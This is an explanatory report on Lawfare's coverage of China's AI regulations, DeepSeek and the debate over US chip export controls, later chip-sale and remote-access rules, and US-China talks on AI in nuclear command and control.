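# Lawfare on China's AI development and US-China AI competition

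## What Lawfare is, and how China regulates AI

Lawfare is a US publication on law and national security. It publishes free articles every weekday and produces podcasts. The Lawfare Institute publishes it in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank where Lawfare's editor in chief, Benjamin Wittes, is a senior fellow. Its contributors have written about the AI rules Beijing sets for its own companies, American limits on selling chips to China, talks between the two governments about AI and nuclear weapons, and the claim that the two countries are in an AI race.

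Lawfare's small staff of editors and correspondents edits and publishes articles by outside contributors, including former officials, practising lawyers, journalists and academics. Its own podcasts are less formal. On Lawfare Daily, a host interviews a guest. In one episode Kevin Frazier, now a senior editor, talked to Scott Singer of the Oxford China Policy Lab about China's AI ambitions, and Lawfare warns that the machine-made transcript may contain errors. Scaling Laws is a similar series about AI. Jordan Schneider, a Lawfare contributor, hosts ChinaTalk independently, and Lawfare carries episodes with the notice that it "exercises no editorial control over this podcast". Opinions voiced on ChinaTalk are therefore the speaker's, and opinions in signed articles are likewise the writer's.

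Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video, and a large language model is the kind that produces text. Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run these models. Export controls are US rules that require a licence to sell listed goods abroad, or forbid the sale. The relevant goods here are advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A reasoning model is a language model trained through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to work through a problem at length before answering. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all mental tasks, though authors define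 it differently.

### One application at a time

China has no general AI law. Instead, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has written a separate regulation for each use of AI that worried it, and added another whenever the last one fell short.

The series began with rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a feed. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022 and do not contain the term "artificial intelligence". *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, traces them to a dispute over Toutiao, which by 2016 was the most popular news app in China. Toutiao was made by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder told a business magazine that the app needed no editor-in-chief and should not teach its readers values.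 Later that month the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, replied in an editorial that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Sheehan argues that the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but now an algorithm was making the choice.

This history explains the clauses on "positive energy" and the requirement that platforms intervene manually in their lists of trending topics. Other clauses have little to do with propaganda. Users may switch off recommendations. Companies may not use algorithms for "unreasonable" price discrimination, and they must protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. The clause on workers stems from a 2020 magazine article about the dangers delivery riders faced because of the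 routes and delivery times their apps set. The article drew on research by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry.

The same regulation created the algorithm registry, a government database where providers file information about algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. Later regulations reuse the registry.

The next rules, in force since 10 January 2023, cover "deep synthesis", meaning synthetic text, images, audio and video. Providers must watermark the content their systems generate, label it conspicuously if it might mislead the public, and remind users to get consent before altering someone's face or other biometric features. Regulators were originally worried about deepfakes. In February 2019 an internet user swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from an old television drama, and two months later a committee of China's legislature proposed banning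 such fabrications in the civil code. The technology company Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a milder name than "deepfakes", and the regulators adopted it. They signed the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Chatbots immediately exposed gaps in the new rules. Labels suit fake videos better than text, and the rules covered only services provided over the internet. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI, open for public comment until 10 May (Inside Privacy, *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI*, 2023). Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, singled out the requirement that both the training data and the chatbot's answers be "true and accurate". No developer could guarantee that for text scraped from millions of websites, or for a model prone to making things up. Scholars and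 companies debated the draft in public. The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, is dated 10 July 2023 and took effect on 15 August. *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (The China Project, 2023) called the turnaround unusually quick.

Comparing the draft with AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an English translation in an online archive of AI laws, shows the changes clearly. Three of the deletions below come from a legal blog's commentary, *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023).

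| Matter | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Providers ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take "effective measures" to increase these |
| Answers | Must be true and accurate | Providers take "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Illegal output | Providers retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Providers stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it; no deadline |
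| Users' real names | Providers verify them | No such duty in this text |
| Profiling of users | Forbidden | No ban, but no collection of unnecessary personal information |
| Work not offered to the public | No express exemption | Exempt |

The regulators relaxed requirements that engineers could not meet, but they changed much less in the political clause, which the party cared about. Irene Zhang's *China's New AI Regulations* (2023) quotes the draft's Article 4, which required generated content to "embody the Core Socialist Values" and avoid, among other things, anything that might disrupt the economic or social order. The final Article 4 drops the catch-all about disruption. It keeps the socialist values and the bans on subversion and separatism, and also prohibits content that harms the nation's image.

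Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Selling access through a programming interface counts as providing a service, so the Measures still cover a firm that leaves the chat interface to another company. If a service provided from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it. Because these duties apply only to public services, they do not cover even a very capable model if its maker uses it only in-house.

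### What a chatbot provider has to do

A company in Shanghai that wants to open its language model to the public must complete a security assessment and file with the algorithm registry. Article 17 of the Measures imposes these duties on generative services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define the phrase, and regulators apply it to public-facing chatbots and image generators generally, though it seems to fit a social network better than a homework helper. The burden looks light on paper, because the 2022 rules, to which Article 17 refers, let a provider file within ten working days after the service starts.

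Practice now differs considerably from that. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk's newsletter, is the best public account. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had taken AI companies through the process, and found two procedures running in parallel.

Our Shanghai company starts with the ordinary registration, in which it describes the service, the type of algorithm behind it and where people will use it, and attaches a security self-assessment. The lawyers regarded this step as largely a formality. For a public chatbot, the authorities then open a second procedure, which lawyers call "large model registration", though the CAC does not use that name. The company must submit its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions, a longer self-assessment and its user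 agreement. It also sets up test accounts so that officials at the provincial office of the CAC can question the model before its public release. Some lawyers said that the CAC had passed this work to outside agencies.

The CAC has not disclosed what the testers ask. All the insiders agreed that the top priority is "content security", or whether the chatbot produces material the state forbids. If officials dislike the answers, the company trains the model a little further and submits it again. No company formally fails, but one can spend a long time repeating this process.

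According to the CAC, 190 models had registered by August 2024. The authorities publish only successful registrations, so the pass rate is unknown. In May 2024, the Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had registered. This is a poor proxy for the pass rate because research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them.

Two leading scholars disagreed on whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reported that, according to lawyers, many firms now only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan held that regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. For public chatbots, Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view, since officials test before launch and can keep a product offline.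 This evidence is limited because the lawyers contradicted one another, for instance on whether provincial offices run tests or just forward paperwork, and described a procedure that kept changing. One said the CAC could not keep up with the filings and was considering reserving the thorough version of the procedure for high-risk models.

After launch, the company is responsible under Article 9 as the *producer* of what its chatbot generates, much as a publisher would be. It must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. Penalties come mostly from older laws on cybersecurity and data. If those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn the company, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

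### Who shapes the rules

Lawfare carried two ChinaTalk episodes in which Schneider interviewed Sheehan about how China regulates AI. The first dates from February 2023, before the CAC had published its draft on generative AI. The other guest was Hadrien Pouget, also of Carnegie, who had written a Lawfare article titled *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards That Do Not Exist*. Pouget argued that the European Union meant to cover all of AI with one law and leave the detail to technical standards, but that nobody knew how to write a reliable standard for systems that fail in unpredictable ways. Sheehan contrasted this with China's method of regulating one application at a time, and said Americans could watch both experiments to see which proved more workable.

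In the transcript *TikTok Live Show + AI's Regulatory Future* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), Sheehan also describes finding the CAC's instruction manual for the registry with a colleague, Sharon Du. Its screenshots showed that companies had to list every public and private dataset they used and declare any use of biometric data. Sheehan compared this to "model cards", the short fact sheets that some American researchers want developers to publish with each model, except that the Chinese version is compulsory and most of it goes only to the government. He expected the registry to help officials learn how algorithms work so that they could later control them, as they had learned to control social media. He also guessed that Chinese chatbots might end up with crude blacklists of words. The keyword list in today's filing package partly supports this guess, though it does not show that companies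 rely on blacklists alone.

Much of that episode dealt with research ties. Sheehan estimated that American and Chinese scientists write almost five times as many AI papers together as scientists from any other pair of countries. He argued in Welch and Schneider's first transcript, *AI's Regulatory Future* (2023), that cutting those ties would not keep the results from China, because researchers post them online for anyone to replicate. Schneider doubted that researchers would keep publishing openly once the results were worth billions.

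Sheehan returned in ChinaTalk's *How China Regulates AI* (August 2023) to discuss his July paper. He mainly argues against the belief that Xi Jinping dictates AI policy. Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. An event in the world, such as ChatGPT, creates a problem. Xi's priorities and party ideology determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists then argue over remedies, and finally the ministries write the text. Ideas also move back and forth between the layers. Xi sets a direction and can veto, but Sheehan found no sign that he had managed the AI rules in detail. State media had not credited him with directing them, and the rules lacked the uncompromising style of his known interventions.

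The ministries also compete. The CAC drafted the first two regulations without other government bodies, though often with experts from think tanks under rival ministries. It brought in other bodies as co-signatories at the end, which gave them a stake in enforcement. The Interim Measures followed the same process on a larger scale. The Library of Congress, in *China* (2023), lists six regulators besides the CAC, including the economic planning agency and the science ministry. Both have an interest in a growing AI industry, so their involvement is consistent with the softer final text, but it does not prove that they softened it.

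Sheehan's method has this weakness in general. He starts from the finished regulation and traces its phrases back through state media, academic articles and committee slides. This is good evidence of where an idea came from, but weaker evidence of who decided to adopt it, because those decisions happen in private. His case is strongest for the clause on delivery workers, which followed the outcry within a year. When CAC staff first met companies about their filings to the registry, they reportedly understood little of the technical detail, and the companies used metaphors instead.

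### A brake, or a signal of support?

Critics of the rules expect them to hold Chinese AI back. According to ChinaTalk's *AI in Chains*, providers must suppress the wide range of content that the state regards as false or harmful, whether or not they have a good technical way to do so. If they censor the training data, the model learns from less varied text and probably performs worse. The filing procedure also causes delays, and Bit Wise suggests that some firms may turn to business customers, or launch abroad first, while they wait for approval at home.

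Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the rules have nearly the opposite effect. Zhang focuses on what legal scholars call the expressive function of law, its power to change behaviour by conveying information and coordinating people, apart from any sanction. On this view, investors, local governments and companies learned from the Interim Measures that Beijing wanted the industry to grow, and the Measures gave them common terms on which to proceed. The rules do little to protect the Chinese public. Zhang expects the leniency to help Chinese firms in the short run but warns that it could lead to serious accidents.

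Much in the text supports Zhang. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight, and Article 6 promotes chips, shared computing resources and public training data, which would be unusual in a regulation meant mainly to restrict. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "reduce compliance costs for enterprises". The argument that the rules act as a brake, by contrast, rests on a prediction about model quality. A count of 190 approved models cannot test that prediction, since an approved model may still be worse than it would have been without the rules. But DeepSeek, whose chatbot falls under the same rules, is some evidence against the view that they would cripple Chinese developers.

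Zhang's account looks weakest on the filing, which is much more than a formality for a public chatbot. But the testing focuses on forbidden content, which fits the other half of Zhang's argument, because that focus protects the party's control of information and does little for a user who gets bad medical advice from an approved chatbot. Chinese regulation can be strict about politics and lenient about most other things, and Americans who argue that regulating AI at home would mean losing a race with China tend to cite whichever half suits them.

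### Since 2023

Later rules, starting with one on labelling, complicate the charge that the public gets nothing. The Interim Measures had only referred to the deep synthesis rules on labelling, so the CAC and three other bodies wrote a separate regulation, in force since 1 September 2025. It requires visible or audible labels on synthetic content and hidden labels in the file's metadata.

Companion chatbots were a larger gap. IAPP's *China's new AI rules*, from an association of privacy professionals, describes concern about emotional dependence and manipulation, especially among minors and older people, and notes that the 2023 Measures offered limited guidance on such services. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other bodies issued interim measures on "human-like interaction services", in force since 15 July. They cover systems that imitate a human personality in continuous emotional exchanges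 with users. Such services may not generate content for minors that encourages unsafe behaviour or provokes extreme emotional reactions, according to *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. A few weeks earlier, regulators had also issued ethics rules. Organisations whose AI work poses ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and some projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need review by outside experts, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). These duties address harm to users much more directly than anything in the 2023 text, but it is not yet clear how strictly officials will enforce them.

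China still has no general AI law. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would prepare one, and observers expected a first draft in late 2024. Sheehan thought the separate regulations were building towards it. Chinese legal scholars wrote their own version, which CSET translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), but it had no official standing. As of late 2026 the CAC and its partner ministries still regulate one application at a time, and the 2023 measures are still "interim".

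## DeepSeek and the case for and against US chip controls

DeepSeek began in May 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. In December 2024 it released V3, a general language model. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which matched or nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming. DeepSeek gave away the weights, described much of the method in a paper, and offered R1 at about one twenty-seventh of o1's price.

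By 27 January DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. That day shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17%, wiping out more than $600 billion in market value. Nvidia's investors had assumed that better AI would need ever more chips, and US policy towards China rested on much the same assumption.

Much of the alarm came from a single number. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, works it through from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. Training took 2,788,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). At an estimated rental price of $2 an hour:

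2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

This is what it would cost to rent the chips for V3's final training run. It excludes chip purchases, the data centre, staff, all earlier experiments and the further training that turned V3 into R1. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor consultancy that CSIS quotes, estimated from anonymous industry sources that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times as much. A rival might repeat the final run for under $6 million, but only if it already had the chips and the know-how, which very few companies did.

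### The chips DeepSeek could buy

The controls date from October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data with each other. A chip that exceeded only one limit stayed legal. Officials thought Nvidia would need years to design such a chip.

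US officials didn't know that Nvidia could alter finished chips. Its A100 contained electrical fuses for switching off defective parts. Nvidia blew some of them to slow the interconnect without reducing processing power, and could legally sell the resulting chip, the A800, to China. It re-engineered the newer H100 slightly to make the H800. Former officials told CSIS that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban the two chips until October 2023. In the year between the two sets of rules, Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China, though some of that came from chips with little use in AI. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had far less processing power but fast memory, which makes it poor for training models and good for running finished ones.

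### Ball's defence of the controls

In *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, published in Lawfare the day after the crash, Dean Ball (2025) denied that R1 showed the controls had failed. He was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University.

Ball began with the training method. A developer gives an ordinary language model mathematics or coding problems whose answers a computer can check, and rewards it for getting them right. The model learns to write out longer chains of working and starts to correct its own mistakes. The idea is fairly simple, and trying it at this early stage did not take enormous computing power. OpenAI had kept the details secret, but export rules cannot stop good researchers from finding an algorithm for themselves.

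Ball's next premise was that DeepSeek had trained on A800s and H800s, so R1 tested the faulty 2022 rules and provided little evidence about the corrected ones. CSIS reached the same conclusion. Exactly which chips DeepSeek used is less certain. Many of its engineering tricks get round a slow interconnect, which suggests that it used H800s. But in a later Lawfare podcast, Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws* (2025), Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security said it was generally understood that DeepSeek had trained on H100s, obtained before the controls took hold or through smugglers. According to CSIS, no one could ever legally sell an H100 to China, so any that DeepSeek had were contraband. In that case, R1 would partly reflect a failure of enforcement, which doesn't show that chips are unimportant.

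Distillation also helps followers, because it costs much less than building the stronger model did. V3 often identified itself as an OpenAI model, and Ball thought it very likely that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs. V3's self-identification was suggestive at best, since a model could learn it from the many ChatGPT answers already on the web. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has since made a more specific accusation against Chinese labs, reporting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much their models gained, but the report does show that hardware controls do not prevent distillation.

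Ball's conclusion depends mostly on a claim about what the controls are for. A country gets economic and military benefits from AI by running it for millions of people, which keeps chips in constant use. Ball thought the controls were best understood as denying China the computing power to do that, and they were never likely to stop a single company from reaching a particular benchmark score.

This aim is sensible but narrower than the one officials had. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on *Scaling Laws* that the Biden administration had wanted to cripple China's advanced AI industry while still selling China enough weaker chips to keep it from building its own. By that standard, the controls at least partly failed when DeepSeek produced R1.

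Ball also criticized US domestic policy. Meta was the only American company releasing frontier models with open weights, and Congress had nearly given the Commerce Department authority to ban such releases. Ball thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks until models became capable of something like large autonomous cyberattacks. He was also concerned about state legislatures, which analysts expected to introduce as many as a thousand AI bills in 2025. He feared a patchwork of vague rules that would make the US lose its lead, and singled out a Texas bill that would have created a powerful AI regulator.

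### Did scarcity help DeepSeek?

A day later, the Brookings Institution, Lawfare's publishing partner, carried nearly the opposite view. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. Chinese engineers couldn't solve problems by buying more chips, as American companies could, so they learned to use fewer. Once China makes its own advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the better methods. The commentary also pointed out that there is a black market in chips and that companies can easily rent computing power in another country without owning any chips.

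Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim replied in *DeepSeek's Lesson* (RAND, 2025). They pointed out that efficiency improves across AI, and that the computing power needed for a given result had halved roughly every eight months over the previous 12 years. Scarcity may push engineers to save compute, but it also limits how many experiments they can run. If less compute produced better research, small startups would lead the field, and they don't. American companies can also read DeepSeek's papers and use the same techniques on far more chips.

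I think the best evidence for Brookings is the fit between DeepSeek's methods and its hardware.

 

The 2022 rules led to the H800's slow interconnect, which DeepSeek invented ways to work around. CSIS judged that American labs had already found some of DeepSeek's innovations privately and that others were new. The controls therefore probably shaped what DeepSeek discovered. Determining whether they sped up its progress overall would require a comparison with a DeepSeek that had all the H100s it wanted. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the chip embargo the company's main constraint, though he had reason to say so because he wanted more chips.

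Later evidence could still favour one side. If Brookings is right, Chinese labs should keep producing methods that richer American labs lack, and should catch up even as the rules tighten. If Ball and RAND are right, American labs should pull ahead as they install newer chips, and Chinese companies should struggle to serve their users. Smuggling, rented chips and distillation make the evidence harder to interpret, because a Chinese lab could do well through any of them, and its success wouldn't show that scarcity had helped it.

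### The gap since R1

Ball wrote that the gap "could widen yet again" as American data centres filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. By July 2026 many people believed it had narrowed instead. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in a test of front-end coding, and Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had "all but erased" the American lead.

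Researchers usually measure the gap as the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a fair proxy for the gap between the US and China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index combining many tests, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) used a related one. Epoch AI, a research institute, has its own index. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separated public tests from private ones, whose questions developers mostly cannot see. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them private.

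| Measure | Around V3 and R1 | In 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | 130 days (R1) | 95 days (Kimi K3); 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| yaroslavvb | 9.8 months (V3) | About 2 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | No figure | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | Near its smallest | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | Near its smallest | 8 to 10 months |
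| CAISI | No figure | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

The disagreement is mostly about which tests to trust. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI gave it 90% on a well-known public science test, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on a private programming test. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results deserve more weight. According to the LessWrong post, outside hosting companies sometimes run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro itself and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

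Ball's forecast therefore holds up fairly well on private tests but poorly on public ones. Kimi K3 fits the same pattern. A week after its release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a reason, which is plausible because safeguards on the public versions of American models mean a copier would see little of this work. These were preliminary tests of one skill, and K3.1 Pro has since moved closer on Raschka's index.

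It is harder to say that chips caused the gap. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China. If so, Chinese labs stayed close partly by using chips the US had tried to deny them.

Ball's point about serving users has held up better. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. But Moonshot also planned to publish the weights so that companies elsewhere could run K3 on their own chips. Ball's argument did not account for this. A Chinese lab can spread its model around the world on other people's hardware, although this does not increase computing capacity inside China.

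The complaint about open weights also looks right. Raschka found the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind its Chinese counterpart in December 2026. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, has turned against a world dominated by open weights, calling it "a dystopian hellscape". The condition in the 2025 article may soon be met, since K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks and it completed the simulated attack in one of ten tries. The warning about state laws has less evidence behind it. Texas passed a much narrower law in June 2025, without the powerful regulator, and none of the measured gaps can be traced to state legislation.

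### Selling chips for a share of the money

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 and implied that it would refuse to grant one. But in July it said it would grant the licences, and in August the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15% of the revenue from such sales.

Alan Rozenshtein, Lawfare's research director, discussed the deal on *Scaling Laws* with Egan, Winter-Levy and Peter Harrell, a former Biden White House official. Egan objected that China could not make an equivalent of the H20, whose fast memory suits reasoning models because they do so much of their computation after training. Labs can also use such chips to generate training data for the next model. Egan also worried about allies, because the Netherlands and Japan had restricted their own companies' sales of chipmaking machines at American request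 and now saw Washington taking a cut of sales to China.

The guests also debated whether the deal was legal. The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo, which made it a tax rather than a fee for a service. A 15% share of revenue looks like the same kind of charge. The export-control statute also forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The government's best reply is that the companies agreed to pay, but it is doubtful that consent can make an unconstitutional payment legal. A challenge would be hard to bring in practice because the companies with the clearest right to sue wanted the sales.

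The next deal covered the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, and took a different legal form. A rule in force since 15 January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, subject to conditions such as independent testing in the US, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Technopolis News reports that the chips passed through the US on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The Constitution allows duties on imports, so this at least looks less like an export tax.

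Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that chip exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Beijing was also holding chips back. It admitted the first H200s only in August, under its own import licences, and required ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in November.

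On the podcast, Winter-Levy had set out the argument over selling American chips to China. Supporters hoped that access to them would weaken China's drive to make its own. Critics replied that China was already committed to making its own chips and would take the American ones without slowing down. Beijing later turned away most of the H200s it could have had, apparently to protect demand for Chinese chips. That counts against the supporters' view, but it also means the critics overestimated how many chips China would accept.

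### The rule of November 2026

Brookings warned in January 2025 that Chinese companies could rent chips abroad. BIS closed much of this gap in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting its chips between buildings. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

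The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. Ball had warned that the Diffusion Rule might push countries such as Malaysia towards Chinese hardware, and the new rule carries some of the same risk.

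BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, an unusual statement from the agency responsible for it. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the dispute behind it, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

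### Keeping Chinese technology out

Export controls govern what leaves the US, so they don't stop Americans from using DeepSeek. In early 2025 the states of Texas, New York and Virginia, along with Australia and Taiwan, barred its app from their government devices, but these bans don't apply to private users.

The Commerce Department has a much broader power under a May 2019 executive order, which lets it block future deals in information technology from "foreign adversaries", including China, if they pose an undue or unacceptable security risk. The department can ban a single product or a whole category, and Sherman (2026), in *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy*, says the power could cover AI models. The ICTS office, which uses this power, had acted only twice by February 2026. It banned software from the Russian security company Kaspersky in 2024, and restricted internet-connected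 cars with Chinese or Russian ties in January 2025.

After the administration pushed out two of the office's key officials, Justin Sherman, a contributing editor at Lawfare, wrote that the dismissals were part of a wider retreat that included cuts at the government's cybersecurity agency and wavering over H20 and H200 sales. Foreign equipment is slow and expensive to remove from American networks. Many rural telephone companies were still using Huawei and ZTE equipment years into a programme to replace it.

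Sherman had worked on a related programme at the Justice Department, and the article makes a stronger case for the power than for the office's record. Two actions in nearly seven years suggest that the office was slow even before the dismissals. Open-weight models would be a further difficulty. The department could ban DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to the company, but a copy of R1 running on an American company's own servers need not send anything to China. Americans had been downloading those copies since January 2025.

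## US-China talks and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The US can restrict chip exports on its own, but it needs China's agreement to keep AI out of China's nuclear forces. Shortly before Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in November 2023, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the two presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads and in autonomous weapons such as drones. They made no such pledge, but agreed that their governments would discuss AI risks in general. Biden's aides said that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's senior foreign-policy official.

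Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, published soon afterwards, argued that the Americans had aimed too high. Their proposal concerned nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders, and transmit and carry out orders to use nuclear weapons. Even a non-binding promise on this was ambitious because the two governments seemed to have had few direct conversations about military AI.

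The US also had nothing new to offer. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review it had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, so it would not have had to give anything up to make a joint promise. That may have made China less willing to agree. People tend to think less of an offer because an adversary made it, which is known as "reactive devaluation". A Chinese official who generally favoured human control could still wonder why the US was so keen on this statement.

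Trust was low, and neither side could easily verify that the other was keeping a promise. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not what software a commander is using, and neither country would let the other inspect its most secret computers. Even if one allowed an inspection, it could change the software the next day.

Reactive devaluation is only a possible explanation, and outsiders can't test it. There is firmer evidence that other countries disliked the idea too. In February 2023 the US proposed a political declaration on military AI that included a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, but the November version omitted it. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the United Nations that the US had removed the clause so that it would not become "a stumbling block" for countries thinking of signing. Jenkins did not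 name the countries that objected, but the US was seeking their support, so rivalry with the US probably doesn't explain all of the resistance.

The Lawfare article concluded that it "may take a while" before the US and China reached a shared view on autonomy in nuclear command and control, and that legally binding agreements on military AI would be even harder. Its author expected countries to make progress alone or in small groups unless a crisis forced the issue.

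### Geneva and the shortage of experts

The general talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans sent technology specialists, led by Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The Americans wanted to discuss the technology's risks and China's misuse of it. The Chinese delegates, as diplomats responsible for the whole relationship, also complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

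Few people could have bridged this gap. In Frazier, Singer and Patja's *Scott Singer on AI and US-China Relations* (2024), the transcript of the Lawfare Daily interview, Singer gave a personal estimate that fewer than ten people outside government in the US and allied countries had deep expertise in both Chinese AI and the diplomacy around it. His explanation was plausible, since far fewer foreigners had been able to live in China and build relationships there since the pandemic. Chinese AI specialists would speak fairly openly off the record, but there were so few of them that a researcher who repeated their remarks might identify them.

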